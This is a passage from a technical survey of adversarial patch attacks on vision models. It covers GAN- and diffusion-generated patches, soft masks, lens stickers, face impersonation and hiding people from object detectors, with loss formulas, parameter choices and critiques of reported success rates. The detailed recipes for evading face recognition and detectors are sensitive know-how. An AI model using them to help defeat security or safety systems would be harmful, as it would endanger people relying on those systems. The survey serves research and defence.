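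The discriminator evaluates the patch together with its immediate surroundings in the 2020 version, and within the whole picture at that scale in the 2021 version. Because the generator learns from only one picture, it can match the colours and texture at one particular spot, which PS-GAN can't do.

The results can look like a faint film over part of the picture, and *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* compares them to transparent masks. The changes to individual pixel values can still be large, up to about 200 on a scale of 255 in 15 examples that Bai and colleagues examined.

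### What a patch costs per picture

Luo and colleagues criticise earlier methods for needing large amounts of training data. Their own method needs only one picture, but each new picture requires a new chain of generators and discriminators. Bai and colleagues trained 100 models for 100 test pictures, using a workstation with four graphics cards. They chose a small sample partly because running the method on all of ImageNet was infeasible. They don't report the time per picture, so readers can't use these papers to compare the method's total computing time with PS-GAN's.

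Once trained, a model can produce many patches for its picture, and the team drew 1,000 from each model. An attacker with a new picture would have to train a new model, whereas PS-GAN's generator can be reused. Having to retrain matters less for a fixed object such as a road sign, because the attacker has time to prepare.

The patches covered less than 2% of each picture. In the white-box test, they fooled Inception V3, an image classifier, 99.6% of the time, compared with 88.0% for PS-GAN and 56.9% for Brown and colleagues' method. The black-box test used the same 100,000 patches on other classifiers. The patches fooled GoogLeNet 99.3% of the time, MobileNetV2 90.5% and MNASNet 83.7%. On two models trained to resist adversarial examples, the rates were 60.2% and 79.5%.

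Some of the black-box successes against GoogLeNet could be mistakes it would have made without a patch, because Bai and colleagues count every wrong answer as a success and give no error rate for clean pictures in this test. Every method in the comparison fooled GoogLeNet at least 97% of the time, including Brown and colleagues' patch, which did far worse on Inception V3. The success rate for the new patches also barely varied between the ten classes of pictures, from 99.2% to 99.4%. On MNASNet, the new patches scored within half a percentage point of PS-GAN and LaVAN, so matching the background brought no clear gain in transfer.

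In a harder test on the street, the team trained patches for five real signs and took 75 photographs with the printed patches and 75 without. Inception V3 recognised the object as a traffic sign in 67 of the clean photographs and 34 of the patched ones. It did not have to read the sign. When the attacker wanted the label "pole", 26 of the 75 attempts succeeded.

The patches were harder for people to spot than PS-GAN's. In a survey with 102 responses, participants flagged them far less often, though still more often than untouched pictures.

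### Stickers shaped to fit a face

A square sticker on a face can cover an eye or the edge of the mouth. Shen, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World*, therefore used a GAN to control the sticker's outline instead of its pattern. Their method, FaceAdv, generates three stickers at once. For each one, the generator produces a square pattern and a black-and-white mask that trims it. The discriminator compares only the masks with a set of real shapes, such as circles and hexagons. Feedback from the victim model guides the pattern and also influences the mask, so that trimming doesn't remove the parts that matter most to the attack.

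The stickers can go on the brow ridges, the bridge of the nose or the folds beside the mouth. Shen and colleagues chose these places with a variant of Grad-CAM, which showed that three face-recognition models relied mostly on areas near the eyes, nose and mouth. During training, they used a 3D model of the wearer's face to bend the stickers so they follow the skin.

Nothing in this training makes the pattern look like a genuine sticker. Shen and colleagues suggest that varied shapes make bystanders less wary, but they concede that people can see the stickers, and they treat stealth as secondary. They report that FaceAdv raised white-box success in physical tests by about 50% over adversarial generative nets, for both dodging and impersonation. FaceAdv therefore shows that better placement and fitting can strengthen an attack, but it doesn't make the stickers much more realistic.

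### The 2025 conditional GAN

*Seeing Isn't Believing* returns to PS-GAN's design. It keeps the seed patch, the U-Net generator, placement by Grad-CAM and the penalty for moving away from the seed. It adds a target class, so that the attacker chooses the wrong answer, and a second measure of similarity to the seed:

L = −log P(target class) + ‖G(δ) − δ‖² + ‖φ(G(δ)) − φ(δ)‖²

Here φ stands for the features that a fixed VGG16 network extracts from an image. Two patches with the same shapes and textures can have similar features even if many of their pixels differ, so the last term penalises changes to what the patch depicts more than small shifts in colour.

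The published method doesn't quite match either part of its title, which describes a context-aware patch from a conditional GAN. The loss has no discriminator term, which a GAN needs, and no term that compares the patch with the background. Only the placement depends on the picture, so the method encourages realism, provided that the seed looks real, but does little to make the patch match its surroundings. The generator receives only the seed, and the target class enters through the loss, so an attacker who wanted a different wrong answer would presumably have to train again.

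The paper claims success rates "consistently exceeding 99%". The full results are less uniform. The smaller patch in the table covers 2% of the picture and the larger one 8%:

| Pictures and victim model | Small patch, random place | Small patch, Grad-CAM | Large patch, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 29.5% | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 5.0% | 97.8% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 2.7% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
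| ImageNet, ViT-B/32 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet, ViT-L/16 | 22.3% | 95.4% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet, Swin-B/16 | 6.7% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Traffic signs, ViT-B/16 | 1.3% | 89.5% | 98.5% |
| Traffic signs, ViT-B/32 | 11.1% | 97.1% | 95.0% |
| Traffic signs, ViT-L/14 | 13.9% | 90.9% | 97.0% |

The claim holds for the large patch on ImageNet, which covers about five times as large a share of the picture as PS-GAN's patch. It doesn't hold for any of the traffic-sign results. Placement seems to matter a lot. A small patch in the centre of the picture fooled ViT-B/32 98% of the time, far more often than the one placed with Grad-CAM.

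The reported success rates may also be unreliable. In the main text, an attack succeeds only if the victim model predicts the target class, but in the appendix any wrong prediction counts. Under the appendix's definition, the 2.7% success rate for ViT-B/16 makes little sense, because that model misclassifies 22% of clean images. For what appears to be the same model and large patch, the success rate is 87.9% with random placement in the main results and 97.9% in the appendix.

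The claim that the attack is black-box is also hard to assess. Grad-CAM runs on a surrogate model, a ResNet-50, so placing the patch doesn't require access to the victim model. But training requires the gradient of the target class's probability, and the paper doesn't clearly explain which model supplies it. The attack is white-box if the gradient comes from the victim model. If it comes from the surrogate, the patches transfer almost perfectly between very different architectures, which would be a remarkable result.

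The comparison with earlier work is inconclusive. It lists PS-GAN as a targeted, black-box attack with unrealistic patches, but PS-GAN's loss only pushes the victim model away from the correct label, not toward a chosen one, and its generator trains against that model.

All of these tests used digital images, and the researchers left printed patches to future work. They called a patch realistic if at least eight of ten people judged it to blend naturally into the scene, but they didn't report how many patches met this standard.

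### Moving the patch to the rim of a sign

Placing a patch with Grad-CAM helps the attack but can make the patch easier to notice. On a speed-limit sign, the area that matters most to the classifier is often the number, which drivers also look at. Ji and colleagues argue that attentive drivers would immediately notice a patch covering the number, and that a patch has to stay on a sign for a long time to be useful. Their method confines the patch to a narrow ring along the sign's edge and leaves the central symbol clear.

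A segmentation model finds the outline of the sign. The ring follows this outline, and its width is 4% of the picture's shorter side. Signs come in standard shapes and sizes, so the same ring could fit many of them.

Ji and colleagues use a generator without a discriminator. They argue that a discriminator and a victim model often give the generator conflicting training signals, and that training is especially difficult when the patch can't change its shape or position. Their U-Net takes random noise, the ring-shaped mask, the picture and a sample of texture from the ring. It outputs corrections to that texture, so the patch starts out resembling the rim.

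Without a discriminator, explicit formulas have to define a good match. The colour terms limit extreme or vivid colours and compare the patch's average colour with the background's. They use ΔE, a measure of colour difference designed to follow human vision. The texture terms compare statistical patterns in the patch and the background. They take effect only when the colours are already close, through the factor

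g = 1 / (1 + exp(−4 * (12 − ΔE)))

The weight g on the texture terms is about 0.0003 at a colour difference of 14, 0.5 at 12 and almost 1 at 10. It is low for large differences on the assumption that texture matters little to an observer while the colour is obviously wrong. The penalty for colour difference stops once the difference falls to 12, although differences above 10 are clearly noticeable on the scale that Ji and colleagues cite. They chose 12 as a compromise between colour match and attack success.

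The ring does not cover the most sensitive part of the sign, but its area compensates for this. It covers just under 10% of the picture on average, and wider rings worked better. On 265 pictures of Chinese traffic signs, the white-box success rate peaked at 80% to 92% across four victim models. These are the best results over 100 epochs of training, so they somewhat overstate the attack's success.

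Ji and colleagues assessed stealth with software that measures how similar the patched picture is to the original. Their ring scored 0.93 out of 1 on structural similarity, but Brown and colleagues' conspicuous patch scored 0.96. A small square leaves most of the picture unchanged, so it gets a high score however odd it looks. These scores are weak evidence of whether a driver would notice the ring, which the researchers plan to test with people.

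For the physical test, the team printed pictures of whole signs on A4 paper, rather than attaching a ring to a real road sign, and photographed them from at most 1.5 metres away. They used the patches that had transferred best in digital tests. The attack succeeded 78% of the time against the model the patches were made for and 43% to 52% against three others. Success fell with distance.

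## How does a soft mask blend a patch into an image?

Eyeglass frames and stickers hide what is beneath them, so a disguised patch has to imitate a real object or redraw the surface it covers. A soft mask instead disguises a patch by mixing it with the background. *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* (Li and Ji, 2021) combines this mixing with a generator that designs a patch for each picture and chooses where to put it. Blending makes a patch fainter but also weakens the attack, and most printed patches can't blend.

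### The arithmetic of one pixel

A soft mask uses the same blending formula as a solid patch, but with mask values between 0 and 1. Suppose that at one pixel the background brightness x is 100, the patch brightness p is 220 and the mask value m is 0.25. The blended brightness x' is 0.75 * 100 + 0.25 * 220 = 75 + 55 = 130.

Rearranging the formula gives the size of the change:

x' − x = m * (p − x)

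In the example, this is 0.25 * 120 = 30. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, so p and x can differ by at most 255, and the change can't exceed 255 times the mask value. That limit is about 64 for a mask of 0.25 and about 8 for a mask of 0.03. The actual limit is usually lower because it depends on the background's brightness. With a mask of 0.25, a background brightness of 100 can rise by at most 39 or fall by at most 25.

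A soft mask therefore reintroduces the limit on pixel changes that patches were meant to avoid. At very low mask values, a patch resembles the faint noise of traditional adversarial examples, but confined to one region.

An attacker who makes a patch fainter must usually enlarge it or accept a weaker attack. For small changes, the effect on the victim model is roughly the sum, over all changed pixels, of each change times the model's sensitivity to that pixel. If the model were equally sensitive to every pixel, halving the mask value would halve the largest possible effect, and the attacker would need twice the area to make up for it. A mask of 0.25 over 4% of the picture would then be about as powerful as a solid patch over 1%. This is only a rough guide, because sensitivity varies between pixels and the effects of large changes don't simply add up.

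### One network for the pattern and the place

PS-GAN and several later methods choose the patch's position before they design its pattern. Li and Ji's method, GDPA, learns both together. An encoder first turns the picture into a set of features. Two smaller networks then use these features, one to draw a square pattern and the other to output two coordinates:

(a, b) = tanh(location output / 3000)

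The tanh function maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, and (0, 0) is the centre of the picture. Li and Ji found the divisor by trial. With a divisor of 100 instead of 3,000, the coordinates quickly reached −1 or 1, the patches ended up in the corners, and the success rate on faces was only 15.6%. The success rate was about 88% with any of the divisors they tried between 1,000 and 7,000.

GDPA places the pattern in the middle of an empty canvas and shifts it to the chosen coordinates. The shift can be a fraction of a pixel, so GDPA computes each new pixel as a weighted average of its nearest neighbours in the unshifted image. If it rounded shifts to whole pixels, a tiny change in the coordinates would usually leave the image unchanged. The gradient would then be zero, and the network couldn't learn where to put the patch.

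If two neighbouring patch pixels have brightness 200 and 100, a shift of 0.3 pixels towards the second gives 0.7 * 200 + 0.3 * 100 = 170, and a shift of 0.31 gives 169. Brightness changes smoothly with position, so training can combine its rate of change with the victim model's gradient to work out which way to move the patch.

The published shift formula contains a mistake. It multiplies the coordinates by half the width of the patch, so a patch could move by only half its own width. Li and Ji describe patches reaching the corners of the picture, so they probably used the picture's width instead.

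GDPA trains its generator only to lower the victim model's probability for the correct label or, in a targeted attack, to raise the probability for a chosen one. It has no discriminator, no collection of real stickers and no penalty for a patch that clashes with the background. The method is generative only in the sense that a network produces the patch, so any deliberate disguise has to come from the mask.

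Li and Ji observed that patches trained on faces resembled eyes, noses and mouths, and often ended up near the real ones. In targeted attacks, the patches resembled the target person's features. A face-recognition model relies on such features, so a patch trained to mislead it may come to look somewhat realistic even if training doesn't reward realism.

### What is soft, and what counts as "invisible"

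GDPA builds its mask from a square of ones on a background of zeros:

m = α * (shifted square)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the opacity of the whole patch. This makes the opacity soft, but the mask is not designed to fade at the edges. It drops straight from α to 0 at the border, except where a fractional shift leaves a one-pixel strip of intermediate values. In the earlier example, a mask of 0.25 reduces the jump in brightness at the edge from 120 to 30, which makes the edge fainter but just as sharp.

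Li and Ji call a patch with α = 1 "visible" because it completely replaces the background. They recommend a small α for "invisible" patches, but give no threshold and report no test with people. In their tests on faces, higher opacity made patches of every size more effective, but patches covering 5% or 10% of the picture came close to their maximum success at α = 0.6. Li and Ji conclude that a large patch can be less visible. This fits the trade-off between area and strength, but a mask of 0.6 still allows brightness changes of up to 153 out of 255, which are far from invisible.

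A variant of GDPA makes its changes harder to see but spreads them over the whole picture, so they no longer form a patch. It limits each change to a maximum set between 6 and 10 brightness levels. On faces, this attack succeeded 82.6% of the time with a limit of 6 and 98.2% with a limit of 10.

### How well GDPA works

Li and Ji tested GDPA on VGG-Face with ten people, on a small network for 16 kinds of traffic sign, and on VGG19, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They compared it with ROA, which searches for the best position with a plain grey rectangle and then optimises a pattern there. The table gives the success rate when any wrong answer counts:

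| Victim model and method | 1% of picture | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ROA | 38.3% | 64.5% | 86.0% | 99.6% |
| Faces, GDPA, random place | 35.4% | 58.8% | 82.7% | 96.5% |
| Faces, GDPA, learned place | 46.3% | 76.4% | 88.4% | 99.5% |
| Traffic signs, ROA | 37.1% | 63.0% | 89.4% | 93.8% |
| Traffic signs, GDPA, random place | 35.1% | 59.4% | 86.3% | 93.5% |
| Traffic signs, GDPA, learned place | 39.6% | 64.1% | 91.3% | 94.3% |
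| ImageNet, ROA | 94.8% | 95.3% | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| ImageNet, GDPA, random place | 91.6% | 93.5% | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| ImageNet, GDPA, learned place | 96.3% | 96.9% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

Learning the position helps most with small patches on faces and hardly matters for large patches. Li and Ji tried 25 fixed positions with the 2% patch on faces. The best, near the eyes, reached 73.9%, only 2.5 points less than when GDPA chose a position for each picture. Most of the benefit on faces thus comes from knowing to place the patch near the eyes, which an attacker could learn once and reuse.

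Targeted attacks on faces succeeded more often than untargeted ones. With the 2% patch, the model identified faces as the chosen target 83.4% of the time, but when training had no target, it misidentified them only 76.4% of the time. This seems odd because identifying anyone else as the target also counts as a misidentification. The untargeted training evidently failed to find many patches that would have worked. A specific target may have given the generator a clearer objective.

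Li and Ji don't state the opacity they used, so it's unclear whether the rates in the table apply to translucent patches. They list 40 stop signs as test data for the traffic-sign model, but a single test on 40 pictures can't give a rate of 39.6%, so the traffic-sign rates must come from a different set or an average. VGG19 also misclassifies 27.6% of clean ImageNet pictures, which may inflate the untargeted rates. The targeted rate of 89.3% with a 1% patch is better evidence, because the model would rarely classify a picture as the target, a fish called a tench, by accident.

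Once trained, GDPA produced patches for all 470 test faces in 2.8 seconds, while the faster version of ROA took 129 seconds. Li and Ji used this speed mainly to generate patches while training more robust models. Some later attempts at invisible patches, such as Dutta and Zhang's IAP, don't use a generator.

### A mask that varies from pixel to pixel

GDPA gives the whole patch one opacity. A year earlier, Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020), in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, had let the opacity vary across the patch, without using a generator. They wanted patches that would work in any scene. Their solid patches became much less effective when the patch's edge was shorter than about 30% of the picture's, but larger patches hide more of the scene. They therefore optimised the pattern and the mask together, with a penalty for hiding too much:

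obtrusiveness = (sum of mask values) / (number of pixels)

L = L_target + γ * obtrusiveness²

L_target falls as the victim model becomes more confident in the attacker's chosen wrong answer. The penalty depends only on the average mask value, so making any pixel slightly more transparent lowers it by the same amount. Some pixels contribute much more to the attack than others, so the optimiser can make the patch transparent where it contributes little and keep it opaque where it contributes most. This produces irregular shapes. The weight γ starts high and falls each time the loss has stayed low for several steps, so the method finds a faint patch first and strengthens it later.

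Fendley and colleagues treat the obtrusiveness score as a measure of how much of the scene a patch hides. It doesn't measure what people notice, and they acknowledge that they haven't tied it to human perception. In an area of 100 by 100 pixels, a faint patch with a mask of 0.2 everywhere has a score of 0.2, and so does a solid patch of 2,000 pixels, about 45 by 45, with nothing around it. The first could look like tinted film over the whole area, and the second like a small sticker with sharp edges. An observer might overlook the film on a textured wall but notice it against a clear sky. The score also ignores colour, so a solid patch that exactly matches the wall scores the same as a bright orange one.

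Fendley and colleagues' formula divides by the patch's own area, so every solid patch would score 1 regardless of its size. Their comparison of large faint patches with small solid ones requires both scores to use the same reference area, as in the example.

The team tested the method digitally on ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, with full access to the model. For each translucent patch, they made a smaller solid patch with the same obtrusiveness score and tried both on 512 new pictures. The translucent patches were more successful overall, whether the target label was easy or hard to produce.

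This advantage doesn't follow from the arithmetic of a single pixel, because patches with equal scores can change the image by the same total amount. Size may explain part of it. If a translucent patch spans 45% of the picture's edge and has a score of 0.4, the matching solid patch spans 0.45 * √0.4, or about 28%. That is just below the size at which solid patches become much less effective. Unlike a solid square, the optimised mask can also keep opacity low on pixels that don't help the attack.

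Fendley and colleagues found much less benefit from careful placement than Li and Ji did. For the 15 easiest target labels, solid patches succeeded 96% of the time when trained for and placed on the most influential part of the picture, compared with 95% for random placement. For the 15 hardest labels, the rates were 48% and 35%, but the team reports that the overall gain was not statistically significant. The patches Fendley's team made had to work in any scene, while GDPA designs each patch for one picture and can exploit that picture's weak spots.

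### Other ways to mix two images

*Eroding Trust In Aerial Imagery* (Lanier, Dhakal and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to blend a patch into an aerial picture, using patches generated by a small GAN and a model that decides whether the picture contains buildings. Direct blending pastes a solid patch. Alpha blending uses a single opacity, as GDPA does, and was tested at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Soft-light blending treats the patch as a diffuse light shining on the background.

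Lanier and colleagues describe soft light without giving a formula. In one common version, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1,

x' = x + (2p − 1) * x * (1 − x)

Patch pixels brighter than mid-grey lighten the background, and darker ones darken it. On a 0–255 scale, a background of 100 and a patch of 220 give a result of 144. The product x * (1 − x), where x is the background brightness scaled from 0 to 1, is never more than 0.25, so the change can't exceed 64 brightness levels, the same limit as with an ordinary mask of 0.25. But the product shrinks to zero as the background approaches black or white, so deep shadows and bright highlights change little, which helps the patch look like part of the surface.

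All three modes reduced the model's accuracy. Direct blending worked well but left abrupt edges. Alpha blending became more effective and more visible as the opacity rose. Soft light was about as effective as alpha blending, and Lanier and colleagues thought it looked the most natural. They judged this by inspecting the pictures themselves, so soft light is worth testing with observers, but its stealth hasn't been shown yet.

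The team also tried planting blended patches in a model's training data so that the model would learn to associate them with pictures that have no buildings. This attack was weak, and at best it reduced accuracy on patched pictures to 89% of the normal level.

### Hiding the seam on a face

Even a faint edge is easy to see on smooth skin, so some attacks on face recognition focus on the border of the patch. Adv-Makeup (Yin and colleagues, 2021) places its patch around the eyes, where people expect a change of colour. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) describes how its generator draws eye shadow there. The method then blends the make-up with the face (survey by Wang and colleagues). It penalises abrupt changes at the border and differences in style between the make-up and the face. The colour can therefore fade gradually into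 the skin, whereas GDPA's uniform opacity leaves an abrupt change.

In *Generating Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Patch via Attention-Guided Adversarial Inpainting*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2023) cut a rectangle out of the attacker's photograph and fill it with new facial features. Filling a gap in a picture with plausible content is called inpainting, and their method, Adv-Inpainting, does it in two stages.

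The first stage uses StyleGAN, a GAN that generates photorealistic faces. One network extracts the attacker's pose, expression and general appearance, and a face-recognition model extracts the target person's identity. The generator combines these features using an attention map, which contains a weight between 0 and 1 for each position in the patch. The higher the weight, the more the generator follows the attacker's appearance there rather than the target's identity. The map works like a soft mask for features inside the generator. The method then pastes the new rectangle over the old one with a mask of zeros and ones, so their pixels don't mix.

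To make the rectangle fit, training penalises differences from the original photograph, with a weight that depends on the distance l from the border:

weight inside the patch = 1 / (0.15 * e^l)

If l is in pixels, the weight is 6.7 at the patch's border, 0.9 two pixels in and 0.04 five pixels in. Outside the patch, it is 1. The generator must therefore match the photograph closely along the border but can change the interior almost freely.

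In the second stage, another network retouches the result. Its discriminator checks small squares of the picture for anything unnatural, and a boundary loss compares pixels on either side of the seam:

L_boundary = ½ * Σ (pixel just inside − pixel just outside)²

Suppose the skin just outside the patch has brightness 150. A pixel of 120 just inside adds ½ * 30² = 450 to the loss, but a pixel of 145 adds only 12.5. Minimising the loss therefore removes a visible step in colour. The loss doesn't measure whether a wrinkle or an eyebrow continues across the seam, so the discriminator and the other terms have to handle that.

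Li and colleagues made the patches on ArcFace and tested impersonation on three other face-recognition models. The patches covered up to 7.6% of the picture. These are the results on a standard collection of face photographs:

| Method | ArcFace (white-box) | CosFace | MobileFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-Makeup | 85.8% | 13.5% | 19.0% | 8.8% |
| Adv-Inpainting, first stage only | 90.6% | 35.7% | 30.8% | 37.4% |
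| Adv-Inpainting, both stages | 92.3% | 40.6% | 35.5% | 43.0% |

The second stage improved the match with the original photograph and made the attack slightly stronger. Most of the advantage over Adv-Makeup was already present after the first stage, which suggests that it comes from the target's facial features and not from hiding the seam. Removing only the boundary loss seems to have lowered the success rate by about one percentage point. The comparison may not be entirely fair, since Li and colleagues ran Adv-Makeup themselves and it was designed to train on several models at once.

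The only evidence for stealth is automatic similarity scores. Adv-Inpainting scored best on all of them, including LPIPS, which compares the features that a trained network extracts from two pictures. But LPIPS is also one of the losses used to train Adv-Inpainting, so its good score partly reflects that training. Li and colleagues argue that natural pictures attract less attention, but they report no ratings from observers.

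### Regenerating the whole face

Another way to avoid a seam is to replace the entire picture. *DiffAttack* (Ahmadieh and Karimian, 2026) does this with Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model that works in a latent space. It encodes the attacker's photograph, adds noise and removes it again. Small trainable additions to the model, called LoRA adapters, steer the result towards the target person. Three surrogate face-recognition models provide the gradients, and a fourth serves as the victim. Each pair of attacker and target needs its own adapters, which train for 45 steps.

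The diffusion model generates every pixel, so there is no border to hide. Ahmadieh and Karimian also tried confining the changes to the face, but often saw halos around the edge. Generating the whole image removes the halos, but the result is no longer an adversarial patch, because no part of the original picture stays fixed and an attacker can't print the change and wear it. The method suits uploaded photographs rather than faces in front of a camera.

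DiffAttack succeeded 84.9% of the time on average across four victim models and two face datasets, compared with 50.0% for TIP-IM, a noise-based attack. DiffAttack's success rate was lowest against FaceNet, at 62.6%.

Ahmadieh and Karimian call the pictures indistinguishable from genuine photographs, but they didn't test this with people, and their own image scores are mixed. DiffAttack scored best of six methods on structural similarity, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure, but second-worst on both overall realism and pixel error. Its pixel error corresponds to a typical change of about 15 brightness levels, compared with about 6 for TIP-IM. The three terms in DiffAttack's loss all concern identity, and none compares the new picture with the original, so the amount of added noise and the short training have to keep the face recognisable.

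### What survives in print

Software can blend a patch into an image using mask values between 0 and 1, but an opaque sticker on a real object has a mask of 1 where it sticks and 0 everywhere else.

An attacker can print the result of a blend instead. In the first example, the sticker would show a brightness of 130, which works as long as the surface around it has a brightness of 100. On a surface of 60, a real blend would give 0.75 * 60 + 55 = 100, but the sticker would still show 130 and stand out more. A printed blend therefore suits one known spot on one object, like the patches of Luo and colleagues that redraw what lies beneath them.

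Fendley and colleagues note that semi-transparent patterns can also be printed, though they tested theirs only digitally. Transparent ink on clear film doesn't follow the blending formula exactly, because it filters the light from the surface below. It can darken a background value of 100 to 75 but can't brighten it to 130, so it can't make half of the changes that a digital soft mask allows.

When a patch is on the camera lens, the lens itself blends it with the scene. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes small, solid dots on a lens. A dot this close is far out of focus, so it blocks only part of the scene's light that would reach each point of the image. If it blocks a quarter of the light at some point, the mask value there is roughly 0.25. The blocked share falls gradually towards the edge of the blur, so an opaque dot produces both the partial opacity of GDPA and the fading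 edges that GDPA lacks.

The same blur prevents the attacker from using fine patterns. *AdvRain* (2023), which imitates raindrops on a lens, names this restriction to blurry dots as the main difficulty. Because the dots carry so little detail, an attacker needs more of them. In a digital test of the 2019 stickers, success was still rising at ten dots, but the researchers used only six on real lenses to keep them inconspicuous.

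Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues (2020), in *The Translucent Patch*, put a translucent pattern on the camera lens to hide stop signs from object detectors, which find and label the objects in a picture. The detectors missed 42.27% of the stop signs but still found nearly 80% of other objects. The attack was weaker than many solid patches in digital tests, but one lens patch can affect every stop sign the camera passes, not just a single sign as a sticker does.

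In *Adversarial Camera Patch* (2023), the attacker can adjust the patch's transparency, position, colour and width. The physical tests used only pink, blue and green patches, far fewer colours than the digital tests. All of these attacks require access to the camera. A driver looking at the road would see an ordinary stop sign, but someone who checked the lens or watched the video might notice the coloured blur.

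## What do pretrained GANs and diffusion models change?

Adversarial generative nets adjust the generator's weights during the attack, so training has to stop before the glasses become conspicuous. From 2021 on, several teams avoided this problem by taking a GAN or diffusion model already trained on a large collection of pictures, leaving its weights fixed, and searching its latent space for an image that fools the victim model. Attackers get better pictures this way and don't have to train a generator. But the patches are usually weaker than undisguised ones, and good evidence that realistic content helps them transfer exists only for face recognition.

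### Searching for a code

An attacker who optimises the pixels of a 128 by 128 patch directly has to adjust 128 * 128 * 3 = 49,152 colour values. BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet, generates an image of that size from a class label such as "dog" and a code z of only 120 numbers. The attacker starts with a random code, pastes the image G(z) into a scene and computes how its pixels should change to fool the victim model. The chain rule converts this into a change in the 120 numbers. After many such steps, the patch is still an image the generator can produce, but it may not look realistic.

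Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021), in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, used this search to hide people from object detectors. A detector draws boxes around possible objects. Each box gets an objectness score, which is the probability that it contains any object, and a probability for each class. The search lowers

L = L_det + 0.1 * TV(G(z))

L_det = average over pictures of max_j (objectness_j * person probability_j)

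The index j runs over the boxes in a picture. If one box has scores of 0.9 and 0.8 and another has 0.7 and 0.8, the products are 0.72 and 0.56, and only the 0.72 counts. The search weakens the first box's detection until its product drops below 0.56, and then weakens the second. During training, the patch goes on the clothes of everyone the detector finds.

Apart from the smoothness penalty TV, nothing in this loss rewards a natural look. Realism has to come from the generator and from a limit τ on the code:

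z_i = min(max(z_i, −τ), τ)

With τ = 1, a value of 2.4 becomes 1, and a value of −0.3 stays the same. The limit matters because the generator was trained on codes from a standard normal distribution, where 99.7% of values lie between −3 and 3. Such codes can produce convincing dogs, but codes far outside this range can produce images that look nothing like dogs.

A low limit therefore favours realism and a high one favours the attack. Guesmi, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *DAP*, measured this on the detector YOLOv3-tiny. Its detection score fell from 100% without a patch to 23.4% with τ = 1 and 13.2% with τ = 100, but the patches at τ = 100 looked unrealistic. Hu and colleagues used τ = 50 by default, which still allows codes unlike any used to train the generator.

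Hu and colleagues expect any method to involve some trade-off between how natural a patch looks and how well it fools the detector. Detectors learn from large collections of photographs to ignore most natural variation, so the more natural a patch looks, the more likely the detector is to ignore it.

### How strong are the GAN patches?

The team trained patches on 614 pictures of pedestrians and tested them on 288 others. They measured mean average precision (mAP), which combines how many people a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. They treated each detector's output on clean pictures as the right answer, so every detector scores 100% without a patch, and a lower score means a stronger attack.

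| Detector | Plain grey patch | Undisguised patch | GAN patch made for this detector | GAN patch made for YOLOv4-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 72.7% | 2.1% | 12.1% | 34.7% |
| YOLOv3 | 74.2% | 22.5% | 34.9% | 37.8% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 67.5% | 8.7% | 10.0% | 21.7% |
| YOLOv4 | 66.5% | 12.9% | 22.6% | 46.8% |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 64.7% | 3.3% | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 61.5% | 39.4% | 42.5% | 60.0% |

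A plain grey patch removes about a third of the score, so only the drop beyond that is due to the GAN images. Compared with the grey patch, the patch made for YOLOv4-tiny has hardly any extra effect on Faster R-CNN. The undisguised patch from an earlier study, trained only on YOLOv2, lowered every detector's score more than the GAN patch made for that detector.

Most of these patches show dogs. When the team used anime faces generated by StyleGAN2, an improved StyleGAN, the score on YOLOv4-tiny fell only to between 34% and 40%, so the choice of subject can matter a great deal. Patch size can also have a large effect. In a separate test with the same detector, the score was 17% with one patch size and 75% with a patch half as wide.

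In the physical test, one person wore a T-shirt with a printed dog patch and another wore an ordinary shirt, about two metres from the camera. YOLOv4-tiny always found the person in the ordinary shirt. It found the person wearing the patch in 24% to 38% of cases in three indoor settings and in 43% to 44% outdoors.

*TnT Attacks!* (Doan, Xue and colleagues, 2021) belongs to the same family and uses a GAN to make universal patches, each of which works on many different pictures.

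### Why patches overfit the surrogate model

In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Patches on Face Recognition with Generative Models*, Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2021) searched a GAN's latent space for a different reason. Their method, GenAP, attacks face-recognition systems that the attacker can neither inspect nor query, so it depends entirely on transfer from a surrogate model.

These systems turn each face into a list of features f and compare two faces by distance:

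D = ‖f(face 1) − f(face 2)‖²

Two photographs count as the same person if the distance between them is small enough. A dodging patch increases the distance between two photographs of the wearer, and an impersonation patch reduces the distance between the wearer and the target. In the main tests, the patch was shaped like an eyeglass frame.

The team first optimised the frame's pixels directly, using standard techniques for improving transfer, such as randomly transforming the picture at each step. The frames fooled the surrogate model, ArcFace, every time, but two results suggested that they were overfitting it by exploiting details peculiar to ArcFace.

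The starting point of the optimisation affected how well the patches transferred. When it started from the attacker's own face, 37% of the impersonation frames also fooled another model, CosFace, compared with 50% when it started from the target's face. Both versions worked perfectly on ArcFace, the surrogate model, so results on it didn't show which patches would transfer.

The other was the effect of limiting how far each pixel could change. Transfer improved as the team raised the limit to about 40 out of 255, then got worse. A higher limit still allows every patch that a lower one does, so the patches that transferred well were still available, but the optimiser moved on to patches that worked better on ArcFace.

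### Why face-like patterns transfer better

GenAP replaces the free pixels with the output of a StyleGAN2 trained on photographs of faces. The generator produces a whole face from a code, and the attack pastes only the part inside a frame-shaped mask. The attack starts from a random code and adjusts it over 100 steps to raise or lower D on the surrogate. It can make the eyebrows thicker or change the colour of the eyes, but it can't easily produce an arbitrary pattern of coloured dots. Xiao and colleagues argue that different face-recognition models respond to facial features in related ways, because all of them rely on these features to tell people apart. This argument gives no reason to expect an arbitrary pattern that affects ArcFace to affect CosFace too.

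The following success rates are for frames made on ArcFace and tested digitally on 400 pairs of high-quality photographs for each goal. Aliyun, like Face++, is a commercial service. "Pasted" means the frame simply shows the same part of the target's photograph.

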